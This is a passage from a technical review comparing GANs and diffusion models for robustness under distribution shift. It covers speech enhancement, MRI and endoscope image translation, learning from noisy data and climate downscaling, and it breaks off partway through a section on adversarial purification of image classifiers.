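In matched conditions, the GAN and BBED scored almost the same. In mismatched conditions, the GAN scored higher and dropped less, losing 0.9 dB on the noisiest group while BBED lost 2.1 dB. With the mismatched gains, a recording that starts at −10 dB would end up with about 4.0 times as much speech energy as error energy after the GAN, and 2.9 times as much after BBED.

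GALDSE came closer to the GAN. It scored slightly higher at −3 to 0 dB (13.54 against 13.41) but 0.8 dB lower on the noisiest group. It learns to predict the clean speech directly instead of the noise. It isn't clear from the paper whether GALDSE uses NCSN++, so a difference in architecture could account for some of its results.

On the noisiest group, the regression model's score dropped by 1.05 dB, close to the GAN's 0.94 dB, and its mismatched score was higher than BBED's. The GAN and the regression model both work in a single pass, which suggests that the single pass did more than the adversarial loss to limit the drop. The adversarial loss may explain why the GAN scored about 1 dB higher than the regression model in both conditions. Shetu and colleagues suspect that repeated refinement removes too much, or oscillates, when the recording is extremely noisy.

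(The mismatched scores for another regression model, NoCoGAN (D), are identical to its matched scores in every group. This may be a copying error, so they are poor evidence that a model can avoid the drop altogether.)

The GAN's lead was clearer on PESQ, a measure that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality on a scale from about 1 to 4.5. In mismatched conditions, the GAN raised PESQ by 0.72, 0.93 and 1.14 in the three groups, from noisiest to quietest. BBED raised it by 0.39, 0.54 and 0.66, and FlowSE, the best diffusion-type model on this measure, raised it by 0.45, 0.62 and 0.79.

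In a test with milder noise and matched training data, a diffusion model did lead slightly on one measure, DNSMOS. GALDSE scored 4.15, against 4.11 for both BBED and the GAN. DNSMOS rates a recording without comparing it to the clean original, so it can't detect fluent speech with the wrong words.

Shetu and colleagues ran a speech recogniser on the outputs to check for wrong words. At −7 to −4 dB, its word error rate was 89% on the noisy recordings, 42% after the GAN and 43% after BBED. At −3 to 0 dB, it was 39% on the noisy recordings, 26% after the GAN and still 39% after BBED. They don't state which dataset these models were trained on, so the word errors are evidence about noisy inputs but not necessarily about distribution shift. Below −7 dB, the transcripts became much worse, and all the generative methods added sounds absent from the original speech.

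The GAN also needed less data. It reached its peak SI-SDR on the milder test with 50 hours of training recordings, while BBED needed at least 200 hours to come close to its own peak. Both models took about 400,000 steps to settle, and the GAN's scores oscillated before then. BBED trained more smoothly, as people often claim for diffusion models, but this did not make it more robust to louder noise.

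This experiment changed only the loudness of the noise, and it tested a task in which the input usually contains most of the answer. Shetu and colleagues expect diffusion to be more useful where the model must generate more of what is missing, for example when it restores lost high frequencies.

### Unseen voices, noises and rooms

Earlier speech research seemed to favour diffusion under distribution shift. *Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement in Matched and Mismatched Conditions Using a Heun-Based Sampler* (Gonzalez, Tan and colleagues, 2023) cites three studies in which a diffusion model trained on one speech database outperformed regression models when tested on another. Each study used a single pair of databases, so Gonzalez and colleagues gathered five collections each of speech, background noise and room acoustics. They trained models on either one or four collections of each kind and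 tested them on the held-out collections. Each training set contained 10 hours of audio in total.

| PESQ gain, familiar → unseen collections | Trained on one of each kind | Trained on four of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (32 steps) | 0.72 → 0.19 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| MANNER | 0.68 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.38 |
| Conv-TasNet | 0.63 → 0.12 | 0.44 → 0.29 |
| DCCRN | 0.41 → 0.11 | 0.34 → 0.23 |

Diffusion had the best score in every column, but its score dropped slightly more than that of MANNER, the best regression model, under both training regimes. The variety of the training data mattered far more than the type of model. On unseen collections, MANNER trained on four collections of each kind gained twice as much as diffusion trained on one of each.

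None of this is evidence against GANs, because all three competitors were regression models with no discriminator. In the NCSN++ experiment, the GAN also outscored regression, so beating regression doesn't imply beating a GAN. The competitors also had different, smaller networks, with 4 to 21 million parameters compared with 28 million for the diffusion model. Shetu and colleagues found that DCCRN did worse than NCSN++ even when both were trained by regression, so some of the diffusion model's lead over DCCRN could come from its network.

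Shetu and colleagues compared a GAN with diffusion on louder noise. Gonzalez and colleagues tested diffusion on new voices and rooms but did not include a GAN. Neither study shows whether a GAN loses more performance than a diffusion model when the speaker or the room changes.

### Medical image translation

Medical image translation turns one kind of scan into another, such as an MRI scan into the CT scan a radiotherapy clinic needs to plan a dose. *Comparative Analysis of GAN and Diffusion for MRI-to-CT translation* (Honey, Helbo and Petersen, 2025) compared the GAN Pix2Pix with the diffusion model Palette on this task. The better version of Palette reached a PSNR of 26.6 dB and an FID of 14, against 26.0 dB and 89 for the better version of Pix2Pix. An automatic tool also outlined organs and bones more accurately on Palette's scans. Palette took about 378 times as long to produce each image.

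The comparison didn't test distribution shift, because Honey and colleagues drew their training and test patients evenly from the same three hospitals. Other GANs may also perform better than Pix2Pix. Honey and colleagues mention that a competition entry based on conditional GANs, trained on data from the same source, reached 28.6 dB. The competition used different test patients, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

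The ranking can also reverse on another pair of scan types. *Do We Really Need Diffusion?* (Pirwass, Glimm and colleagues, 2026) summarises a benchmark by Moschetto and colleagues in which Pix2Pix preserved anatomy better than diffusion and flow-matching models when translating between two kinds of brain MRI.

**Added noise and blur.** In *From Real Artifacts to Virtual Reference*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the translation of degraded endoscope images into clean computer-rendered views that a surgeon could match to a scan taken before the operation. On three datasets, they damaged each image with two effects from a list of seven that included fog, darkness, motion blur and Gaussian noise.

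Wu and colleagues compared four existing GANs with UNSB, a diffusion-based model that also uses adversarial training. UNSB had a higher PSNR than all four GANs on two of the three datasets. When a second network estimated depth from the translated images, UNSB's errors were lower than those of all four GANs on two datasets, though not the same two. On the third, a set of colonoscopy videos, UNSB had the largest depth errors of any method. Wu and colleagues' own system, a GAN that removes the damage from images in one stage and changes their style in another, had a higher PSNR than UNSB on all three datasets and the lowest depth errors.

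UNSB's failures depended on the type of damage. The existing GANs turned Gaussian noise into grainy structures, while UNSB handled it better, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the Gaussian noise it adds during training. On foggy images, UNSB produced blurry results. This is consistent with the concern that learning to remove Gaussian noise may not help with other kinds of damage. However, all the images in each dataset were damaged, so the models had already seen the damage in training. Wu and colleagues ran one test on an unseen dataset but showed only example images from it.

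In *Regression is all you need for medical image translation* (2025), Rassmann, Kügler and colleagues tested models under a shift to a second study population. They trained the models on scans from 1,344 people in the Rhineland Study in Germany to produce FLAIR images, a slow type of MRI that shows brain lesions well, from two more common types. They then tested them on 600 other people from that study and 82 people from a separate one, the Mind-Brain-Body study. Their own model, YODA, can run as a diffusion model or give a single regression estimate.

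| PSNR in dB | Rhineland Study | Mind-Brain-Body study | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynDiff (diffusion with adversarial loss) | 32.4 | 27.3 | 5.1 |
| SelfRDB (diffusion with adversarial loss) | 30.8 | 27.1 | 3.6 |
| Ea-GAN (GAN) | 31.5 | 26.8 | 4.7 |
| YODA, regression | 33.7 | 26.8 | 6.9 |
| YODA, diffusion | 32.7 | 26.4 | 6.2 |
| ALDM (diffusion on compressed images) | 26.6 | 25.8 | 0.8 |
| ResViT (GAN) | 30.5 | 25.7 | 4.9 |

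Neither family clearly did better on the second population. Ea-GAN had a slightly higher PSNR than YODA's diffusion version, and ResViT had the lowest. The top two models combine diffusion with an adversarial loss, so their results don't show which objective is more robust. ALDM had by far the smallest drop, but mainly because it already performed poorly on familiar data.

The models' ranking depends on the measure. On SSIM, which compares local patterns in two images, YODA's regression version led on the second population, and its diffusion version moved ahead of Ea-GAN. Images with a good PSNR can still fail clinically. On Rhineland scans with hand-marked lesions, an automatic tool found lesions less accurately in Ea-GAN's images (an overlap score of 43%) than in those from YODA's diffusion version (56%).

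Some of the drop may come from differences in image style rather than translation errors. The second study used different scanner settings, so its real FLAIR images look different from the Rhineland ones. Rassmann and colleagues point out that a model can translate the anatomy correctly and still score lower because its output has the Rhineland style.

### Why plain regression can be enough

Regression did well in both the speech and the MRI experiments, and Rassmann and colleagues offer a simple explanation. A real scan is the true image plus noise of variance σ². A GAN or a diffusion model learns to make realistic scans, so it adds noise of its own, with variance σ̂². The two noises are independent, and the average squared error per pixel is

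error = error in the anatomy + σ² + σ̂²

A generative model that reproduced both the anatomy and the noise level perfectly would have an error of 2σ². A regression model that predicted the noise-free image would have an error of σ², which is 3 dB better, because it would not reproduce the unwanted noise.

YODA shows the effect within a single network. Diffusion sampling starts from pure noise, which contains no information about the patient, so the network's first estimate relies only on the input scans. Training with squared error pushes that estimate towards the average of the plausible images. The regression version stops at this first estimate, and it scored 1.0 dB higher than full diffusion on familiar data.

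Averaging many diffusion outputs should give nearly the same image as regression, because their random noise cancels. When Rassmann and colleagues averaged ten outputs, the result was almost indistinguishable from the regression image, and PSNR rose from 32.7 to 33.8 dB. In this task, the later diffusion steps had mostly added noise. The ten runs took two and a half hours per patient, compared with 20 seconds for regression.

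Pirwass and colleagues reached a similar result with two separate models. They estimated the fat content of tissue from ordinary MRI scans and tested the models on nearly 23,000 images from the German National Cohort. Inside the body, a small U-Net trained by regression had a PSNR 2.2 dB higher than a diffusion model's, and it ran 208 times faster. The diffusion model faithfully reproduced the background noise.

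Copied noise can't fully explain the U-Net's lead, though. The U-Net also had the lower error on the average fat content of whole muscles, 0.014 against 0.019, and averaging over a muscle removes most random noise. Differences in the two models' training procedures might account for the remaining gap. The study used one scanner type and one protocol, and it included no GAN. Pirwass and colleagues suggest that diffusion might do better on data from many sites, but they didn't test this.

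Regression works less well when an input is consistent with several very different answers, because it tends to predict their average, which may look like none of them. In a small test that translated pelvic MRI to CT, YODA's regression version blurred the inner organs, while its diffusion version gave them invented shapes and textures.

### Learning clean images from noisy ones

Copying the training data causes more trouble when a generator has only noisy images to learn from. A hospital may have thousands of low-dose scans and no clean ones. An ideal GAN or diffusion model trained on them in the usual way would generate equally noisy scans, because it would reproduce the training distribution.

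AmbientGAN, a method from 2018, learns to generate clean images from noisy training data by changing what the discriminator receives. The generator produces an image, a simulator adds the kind of noise found in the training set, and the discriminator compares the result with real noisy images. If the generator's images already contained noise, the simulator would add more, and the discriminator could distinguish them from the real ones. The generator therefore does best by producing clean images.

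Recovering the distribution of clean data from noisy data requires knowing how the noise is distributed. Suppose the noisy data are single numbers that follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 5. If the noise is known to be Gaussian with variance 1, the clean values must have variance 4. If the noise variance is unknown, the clean values could equally have variance 1 and the noise variance 4, and no amount of data would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

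Kaneko and Harada (2019), in *Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the simulator with a second generator that learns the noise. They restricted this generator so that it would produce only noise and the first only clean images. NR-GAN-I requires the noise to be Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, though it can have any strength. The clean images must not follow the same kind of distribution, because otherwise the two could not be told apart. NR-GAN-II instead assumes that rotating noise, shuffling its colour channels or inverting its colours leaves it looking like noise, whereas the same changes make a photograph look wrong.

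The tests covered 152 combinations of method and noise type on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The table gives the FID for three of the 16 noise types. Noise2Void, a denoiser that learns from noisy images alone, cleaned the training set before an ordinary GAN was trained on it.

| FID (lower is better) | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise, smoothed across pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
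| Ordinary GAN | 145.8 | 146.4 | 165.3 |
| Noise2Void, then GAN | 34.6 | 36.4 | 163.8 |
| NR-GAN-I | 26.7 | 40.1 | 163.4 |
| NR-GAN-II | 29.8 | 31.6 | 32.2 |
| AmbientGAN, given the exact noise model | 26.7 | 28.3 | 30.3 |

An ordinary GAN is not robust to noisy training data, but a modified one can be if the noise fits its assumptions. NR-GAN-I matched AmbientGAN on Gaussian noise but failed completely on smoothed noise, where the noise in neighbouring pixels is no longer independent. NR-GAN-II was less accurate on Gaussian noise but worked on all three types of noise tested. On larger photographs of bedrooms, some versions that assumed little about the noise performed less well when its strength depended on the image.

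Diffusion models can learn from noisy images because their training adds Gaussian noise anyway. An image that already contains some can stand in for a clean one at the higher noise levels. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) extends this idea to low-quality, synthetic and out-of-distribution images. According to *SFBD-OMNI* (2025), the method adds noise to a flawed image until it is almost indistinguishable from a good image with the same amount of noise. The method therefore relies on the same overlap between noised distributions that appears in the theory of distribution shift. The model still has to learn fine detail from somewhere else, since the added noise hides it.

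Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Ambient Diffusion*, dealt with missing pixels. If a network's loss covers only the pixels that survive, the network can output anything in the gaps without a penalty. Their solution is to delete a few more pixels and include those in the loss:

L = ½ E ‖ A( h(Ã, Ãxₜ, t) − x₀ ) ‖²

Here x₀ is the complete image, xₜ is the same image with diffusion noise, and h is the network's estimate of x₀. A keeps the pixels that survived the original damage, and Ã keeps those that remain after the extra deletion. Suppose 200 of an image's 1,000 pixels survive and training hides 20 of those. The network receives 180 pixels, and the loss measures the error in its estimate at all 200. The network can't distinguish the 20 hidden pixels from the 800 lost ones, so it has to make a good estimate everywhere.

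Daras and colleagues proved that the ideal network under this loss outputs the average complete image given the pixels it receives. In their experiments, the model learned the distribution reasonably well with up to 90% of the pixels missing. *Ambient Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2024) reports that models trained on damaged data generated worse images than models trained on clean data, but were better priors for reconstruction when measurements were very scarce.

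Daras and colleagues report that Ambient Diffusion outperformed AmbientGAN. This is direct evidence in favour of diffusion, but only for missing pixels, not added noise. The GAN method was also five years older, so progress in network design may account for some of the difference.

For added noise, the closest comparison comes from Urbański, della Maggiora and Yakimovich (2026), in *Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching*. Flow matching is a relative of diffusion that learns a direction of movement from random noise to data. Their method, NR-CFM, first learns to generate noisy images like those in its training set. It then removes the noise with a formula based on the score. For a noisy image y and Gaussian noise of variance σ²,

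average clean image given y = y + σ² · score(y)

In the bell-curve example, the clean values have variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, so the noisy values have variance 5 and the score at y is −y/5. The estimate of the clean value is then y − y/5, or 0.8y. These estimates have variance 0.64 × 5 = 3.2, less than the clean values' 4, because each one is an average of the possible clean values, and averages vary less than the values themselves. NR-CFM applies this kind of correction near the end of sampling, so its samples may lose some variety when the noise is strong.

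Urbański and colleagues found that NR-CFM beat NR-GAN in most of their tests and was competitive with Ambient Diffusion at high noise. The comparison with NR-GAN was not quite fair, because NR-CFM is given the strength and structure of the noise for each training image, while NR-GAN must infer them. It is unclear how much that information helps. In Kaneko and Harada's CIFAR-10 tests on noise that didn't depend on the image, AmbientGAN, which is given the full noise model, beat the best NR-GAN by at most 3.3 FID points. On larger photographs with Gaussian noise, it was 7.4 points better for faces but 5.6 points worse for bedrooms. The current evidence on noisy training data leans towards diffusion and related models. No test yet appears to give both sides the same network and the same information about the noise, as the NCSN++ experiment nearly did for noisy inputs.

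## Which holds up better in new regions and climates?

Global climate models divide the atmosphere into cells roughly 100 km wide. One cell can contain both a wet mountain slope and the dry valley behind it, so its average rainfall is of little use to a town planning flood defences. Downscaling turns this coarse data into fine local maps. A detailed physics simulation of a single area can do this, but it takes a lot of computing time. A network trained on pairs of coarse and fine maps takes less. GANs and diffusion models suit the task because they can produce an ensemble, a set of different fine maps that are all plausible for the same coarse map.

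Downscaling also involves natural distribution shifts that researchers can measure. Near the equator, much of the rain comes from convection, in which warm, moist air rises and cools, so rainfall patterns differ from those in Europe and North America. A model trained on North American rain therefore has to predict unfamiliar patterns in the Amazon. Global warming causes another shift, towards temperatures outside the historical record. In both cases, researchers can check the results against satellite measurements or a detailed simulation.

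### New regions

*Benchmarking the geographic generalization of deep learning models for precipitation downscaling* (Harder, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests models in places absent from their training data. Its benchmark, RainShift, has 12 training regions and six test regions. The models turn hourly weather data at about 25 km resolution into rainfall maps at about 10 km, with satellite data as the ground truth. They were trained on data from 2001 to 2020 and tested on data from 2021 and 2022.

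Harder and colleagues compared a Wasserstein GAN, a diffusion model and a ResNet, which is a convolutional network that gives a single estimate. They trained each model on one region in western North America, then on three, six and all 12 training regions. The GAN and the diffusion model used different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training objective. The table shows the CRPS, for which lower is better.

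| CRPS in mm per hour | GAN, 1 region | Diffusion, 1 region | GAN, 12 regions | Diffusion, 12 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Horn | 0.075 | 0.091 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| Amazon Basin | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.167 | 0.170 |
| West Africa | 0.093 | 0.084 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Horn of Africa | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| Tibetan Plateau | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Melanesia | 0.326 | 0.295 | 0.272 | 0.284 |

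With one training region, diffusion did better in four of the six test regions, though the GAN clearly led in Cape Horn. (Another table in the paper gives diffusion 0.182 in the Amazon, which would put it slightly behind the GAN there.) With three training regions, diffusion led in five of the six. With six training regions, the GAN led in five, and with all 12 it matched or beat diffusion in every test region. Many differences are tiny, but the pattern suggests the GAN needed more varied training data.

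Harder and colleagues also trained models directly on each test region, which shows how much the shift itself affected performance. In Melanesia, the GAN trained on one American region had a CRPS 20% higher than a GAN trained locally, while for diffusion the difference was 7%. In Cape Horn, compared with local training, diffusion's CRPS was 30% higher and the GAN's was slightly lower. The GAN trained on all 12 regions had a CRPS of 0.272 in Melanesia, the same as the GAN trained there.

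Diffusion had a clearer advantage on extreme rainfall. Harder and colleagues compared the 99th percentile of rainfall, the level exceeded in 1% of hours, in the generated and real maps. The diffusion model's values were mostly closer to the real ones than the GAN's, especially in the Amazon and Melanesia, which have the most intense rain. In the drier Cape Horn region, the two models performed nearly equally well.

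The region mattered more than the type of model. Errors are naturally larger in wetter regions, so it is fairer to compare each model with simple interpolation, which smooths the coarse map onto the finer grid. With 12 training regions, the GAN's error (CRPS) was 32% lower than interpolation's in West Africa and 50% lower on the Tibetan Plateau. Within each region, the GAN and the diffusion model differed by at most about 4 percentage points on this measure.

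After training on one region, the ResNet had an average error above 18,000 mm per hour on the Tibetan Plateau. Harder and colleagues think the cause was the logarithmic scale on which the models predict rain. The plateau's inputs are mostly zero, unlike those in the training region, and a few predictions fell outside the normal range. An error of 10 on that scale multiplies the predicted rainfall by about 22,000.

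Quantile mapping, a simple correction to the inputs, fixed this. It replaces each rainfall value in the new region with the value at the same percentile in the training region. It cut the ResNet's error on the plateau to 0.025 and made the three models almost equal in most regions. In Melanesia, all three scored 0.310, which was better than before for the GAN but worse for diffusion. Much of the gap between models trained on one region therefore seems to come from how they respond to unfamiliar rainfall inputs. However, the correction worsened the GAN's CRPS in Cape Horn from 0.075 to 0.093.

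### New global climate models

In *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation*, Rampal, Ward-Leikis and colleagues (2025) kept the region, New Zealand, fixed and varied the global climate model. They trained on daily rainfall from a detailed regional simulation driven by one global model, ACCESS-CM2, and tested on simulations driven by four others. The same regional model produced all the fine maps, so the physics linking large-scale weather to local rain stayed the same. The training data ran from 1960 to 2096, so they included a much warmer climate. The test therefore mainly measures transfer between global models, which warm at different rates, rather than from past to future.

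The study compared a U-Net trained by regression with two GANs, two diffusion models and three flow-matching models. The diffusion and flow-matching models are closely related in architecture to one of the GANs, ResGAN-v2, so this comparison is better controlled than RainShift's. The other GAN, ResGAN-v1, is an older design. Both GANs had a loss term that penalised errors in the heaviest rain. Rampal and colleagues tried adding a similar term to the diffusion models, but the results were poor, probably because those networks predict noise rather than rain.

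The table shows five of the eight models, with scores averaged over the four unfamiliar global models. The first two rows are for the end of the century. The last two are for the percentage change in the wettest day of the year from the historical period to the end of the century.

| | U-Net (regression) | ResGAN-v1 | ResGAN-v2 | ResDDPM (diffusion) | RCM-tFlow (flow matching) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
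| Error in the wettest day of the year, mm | 25.5 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Error in the distribution of daily rainfall, dB | 1.37 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Error in the change in the wettest day, percentage points | 9.0 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| Bias in that change, percentage points | −6.0 | 0.0 | −6.9 | −5.3 | −1.7 |

ResGAN-v2 and ResDDPM are the most closely matched pair, because they share a base network and both add detail to a U-Net's estimate. ResDDPM was better on the wettest day, while ResGAN-v2 was better on the overall distribution of rainfall, perhaps because of its extra loss term. They did about equally badly on the change in extremes.

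The GANs did worst on ensemble spread. Rampal and colleagues generated ten maps for each day of a year held out from training and ranked the true rainfall at each point among the ten values. In a reliable ensemble, all 11 possible ranks are equally common, so the true value falls outside the ensemble's range only 2 times in 11. If the samples vary too little, it falls outside more often and the counts become uneven. On the study's measure of unevenness, where 0 is ideal, ResGAN-v1 scored 0.133 and ResGAN-v2 0.038. Four of the five diffusion and flow-matching models scored about 0.016 or less, and ResDDPM's samples varied slightly too little.

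ResGAN-v1's ten maps for a given day were nearly identical. This resembles mode collapse, but the adversarial loss may not be the main cause. ResGAN-v1's training also penalises the squared error of each sample, which on average is

squared error of the ensemble average + variance of the samples

Squared error on individual samples partly penalizes variety, so the generator can lower it by making its samples more alike. ResGAN-v2 applies the squared error to the average of several samples instead, which greatly reduces this penalty. Its ensembles were much better than ResGAN-v1's, although the two models also differ in other ways. It may therefore be possible to correct much of a GAN's under-dispersion while keeping adversarial training.

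Despite its poor spread, ResGAN-v1 was one of only two models that reliably reproduced future changes in extreme rain. The other was RCM-tFlow, a flow-matching model whose starting noise has more extreme values than Gaussian noise. Rampal and colleagues suggest that this noise, and the GAN's penalty on errors in heavy rain, may have helped. But ResGAN-v2 had the same penalty and still had a bias of −6.9 points, and another flow-matching model with the same kind of noise had a bias of −6.8 points. Rampal and colleagues accept that chance may explain part of the two models' success.

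The other models also failed on the simulation driven by ACCESS-CM2, the global model that supplied their training data, so an unfamiliar global model can't be the main reason they failed. The bias there was −12.7 points for ResGAN-v2 and −11.4 for ResDDPM, much worse than on the unfamiliar simulations. These figures don't isolate the effect of shift, because the global models warm at different rates. Even so, they show that the models had not learned the change in extremes from a simulation that contained it.

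### Why the measures disagree

An invented example shows how a model can have a poor ensemble but get the climate signal right. Suppose a coarse map is always consistent with two equally likely outcomes for a town, no rain or 20 mm. In a warmer climate, the wet outcome rises to 24 mm. Model A always predicts 10 mm. Model B draws many independent samples of 0 or 20 mm and doesn't change when the climate warms. Model C picks one outcome at random each day and repeats it in every sample, but it correctly raises the wet outcome to 24 mm in the warmer climate.

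| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the ensemble average, today | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| CRPS, today | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Wettest day, today (truth: 20 mm) | 10 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| Change in the wettest day (truth: +20%) | 0% | 0% | +20% |
| CRPS, warmer climate | 12 | 7 | 12 |

Average error doesn't distinguish A from B, even though A never predicts a wet day. B scores better on CRPS, and it keeps its lead in the warmer climate, where a perfect model would score 6, even though it misses the whole change in extremes. C has no useful spread on any one day, but over many years it produces the right mix of dry and wet days in both climates. ResGAN-v1 is somewhat like C.

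A model can also get the percentage change right while getting the amounts badly wrong. If rainfall on the wettest day actually rises from 100 to 120 mm, a model that predicts a rise from 50 to 60 mm has the percentage change exactly right but only half the rain. In the New Zealand study, the U-Net was by far the worst of the five models in the table for rainfall on the wettest day, yet its bias in the percentage change was slightly smaller than ResGAN-v2's.

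ResGAN-v1 is therefore a poor choice for forecasting the chance of flooding tomorrow, but it can be a reasonable one for studying rainfall over many decades. It can produce 10,000 years of maps in about a day on one graphics processor, while the diffusion and flow-matching models take about a week, even with only 25 sampling steps.

### Rare storms

Two studies include storms that GANs handled poorly. In one, the New Zealand comparison, neither GAN reproduced the spiral rain bands of a simulated storm that had begun as a tropical cyclone. The diffusion and flow-matching models broadly reproduced them, although one diffusion model greatly underestimated the total rain. Rampal and colleagues warn against generalizing from one storm, since earlier GANs had done well on weather fronts.

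In *Generative climate downscaling enables high-resolution compound risk assessment by preserving multivariate dependencies*, Kutsuna, Ishizaki and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN and a diffusion model on data from 1980 to 2000 and tested them on data from 2004 to 2023. Each model made the grid 50 times finer in each direction. On three days with typhoons near Japan, the GAN's maps of average temperature had large errors across whole areas, while the diffusion model's stayed close to the observations.

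Kutsuna and colleagues suggest that a GAN may be unreliable for weather that was rare in training because it maps the coarse input straight to a fine output. They suggest diffusion might be more stable because it builds the output in many small steps, each guided by the coarse input. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by varying the number of steps or by training one network with both objectives. In the speech experiment that trained one network with both, the GAN performed better than diffusion under unusually loud noise.

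The diffusion model's success also depended on quantile mapping, a correction that Kutsuna and colleagues applied to the outputs of both models. They used data from 2001 to 2003 to remove consistent errors at each location. The table shows the typical temperature error over the whole test period, with and without the correction.

| Root-mean-square error, °C | GAN | Diffusion | GAN, corrected | Diffusion, corrected |
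|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily average temperature | 1.60 | 1.81 | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| Daily maximum temperature | 2.01 | 3.43 | 1.74 | 1.39 |

Before correction, diffusion had the larger errors, especially for maximum temperature. The diffusion scores also come from averaging ten samples, which usually lowers squared error. Simple interpolation with the same kind of correction had an error of 0.95 °C for average temperature, as good as corrected diffusion.

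Diffusion had a clearer advantage in preserving the relationships between variables, such as sunshine and temperature. Its error in these correlations was less than a third of the corrected GAN's, and the correction hardly changed it. This matters for drought, which depends on rain and temperature together. On the most severe droughts, though, the corrected models performed similarly. The overlap between mapped and real drought areas scored 0.324 for diffusion and 0.310 for the GAN, where 1 is a perfect match.

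### Warmer decades than any in the training data

The New Zealand models trained on data up to 2096, so that study couldn't show how a model trained only on the past would perform. *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX* (2026), a review of work linked to an international regional climate project, distinguishes models trained only on the past, which must extrapolate to a warmer climate, from models trained on both past and future simulations, which can interpolate between them.

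In *CORDEX-ML-Bench*, Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on 40 model configurations, including GANs, diffusion models, flow-matching models and a vision transformer, in the Alps, New Zealand and southern Africa. They trained the models on simulated weather from 1961 to 1980 in one version of the experiment and added 2080 to 2099 in the other. In both versions, they tested the models on 2041 to 2060.

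In the detailed simulations, the hottest day of the year warmed by 2.3 to 2.7 °C, depending on the region. Nearly all the models trained only on the past underestimated this, and most predicted 1.5 to 2.0 °C. All of them substantially underestimated the increase in extreme rain. Most models trained with future data as well came within 0.1 to 0.3 °C of the correct warming.

The main exception was a GAN that, even with future training data, predicted only 1.4 °C of warming for New Zealand instead of the correct 2.3 °C. A related GAN was among the ten best models for rainfall, while one of the diffusion models ranked in the bottom half. Results varied widely within each family, so knowing whether a model is a GAN or a diffusion model is little help in predicting how it will handle a warmer climate.

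In *Domain-Adaptive Climate Downscaling Under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Wang, Yadav and Ganguly (July 2026) isolate the effect of adversarial training under this kind of shift. They trained a network called RCAN on simulated US temperatures from 1951 to 2005 and tested it on three later periods under a high-emissions scenario. They trained one version by plain regression, a second with a GAN discriminator, and a third with domain adaptation. In domain adaptation, another network is trained to classify RCAN's features as past or future, while RCAN is trained to make them indistinguishable. This third version used coarse maps of the future in training, but not the fine maps it had to predict.

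| Mean squared error, °C² | 2006–2040 | 2041–2070 | 2071–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 4.55 | 4.64 | 5.01 |
| With GAN discriminator | 4.49 | 4.55 | 4.91 |
| With domain adaptation | 4.15 | 4.17 | 4.39 |

The discriminator reduced the error by only 1% to 2%. From the first period to the last, the error grew by 10% with regression, 9% with the discriminator and 6% with domain adaptation. Adversarial training therefore did no harm under this shift, but it barely slowed the decline in performance. Domain adaptation also uses an adversarial loss, but to reduce the difference between past and future rather than to make the output more realistic. Its advantage may also come from the future inputs that the other versions lacked.

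The study didn't include a diffusion model, so it can't show whether one's performance would have declined more slowly. All three versions still underestimated high temperatures across much of the country at the end of the century. Wang and colleagues think domain adaptation couldn't fully correct this because it aligned mostly ordinary days, which contain little information about unprecedented heat.

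## Do diffusion models defend against adversarial perturbation better than GANs?

A warmer climate or a new hospital changes the data without regard to a model's weak points, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm. Suppose a classifier has loss J, and x is an image with correct label y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise J(x + δ, y), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

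The limit ε is the attack budget. On CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that an attack within this budget reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacked images. It protects best against the kind of attack used in training. In figures that Nie and colleagues compiled, one such classifier had a robust accuracy of 49% against the attack it had trained on, but only 4.8% against one that slightly bends the image. Adversarial purification leaves the classifier unchanged and passes each image through a generative model first. That model can be a GAN or a diffusion model, so the two can be compared on the same task.

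### Defense-GAN and missing modes

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a GAN on clean images, then searches for the latent code whose output is closest to the input image and gives the classifier that output instead. A generator trained on clean images should be unable to reproduce the adversarial perturbation. On handwritten digits, an attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 14.1%, and Defense-GAN restored it to 98.9%.

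The replacement can only be an image the generator can produce. If mode collapse has left the generator unable to produce 3s, the closest output to a clean 3 may be an 8, and the classifier will be wrong even without an attack. If the generator always produced the same 8, no perturbation could change its output, but the classifier would label every digit an 8. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged that a poorly trained GAN lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

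The search can also fail even when the generator can produce the right image. Accuracy on clean digits was 70.4% with a single random starting code and 99.7% with the best of 20. Lengthening the search from 25 steps to 1,600 raised clean accuracy from 92.7% to 99.6%, but accuracy on attacked digits peaked at about 93% and then fell to 90.8%, because a closer match to the attacked image also copies some of the perturbation.

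### DiffPure and the noise level

DiffPure (Nie et al.) adds Gaussian noise to the input image, then runs a diffusion model's denoising steps from that noise level down to zero. The noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. Diffusion models also cover the range of real images better than GANs do, so they are less likely to be unable to produce the kind of image needed.

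On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds roughly as much noise as the first 100 steps of the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues. This multiplies pixel values, which run from −1 to 1, by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.06 on the same scale, so the standard deviation of the noise is about five times the attacker's limit.

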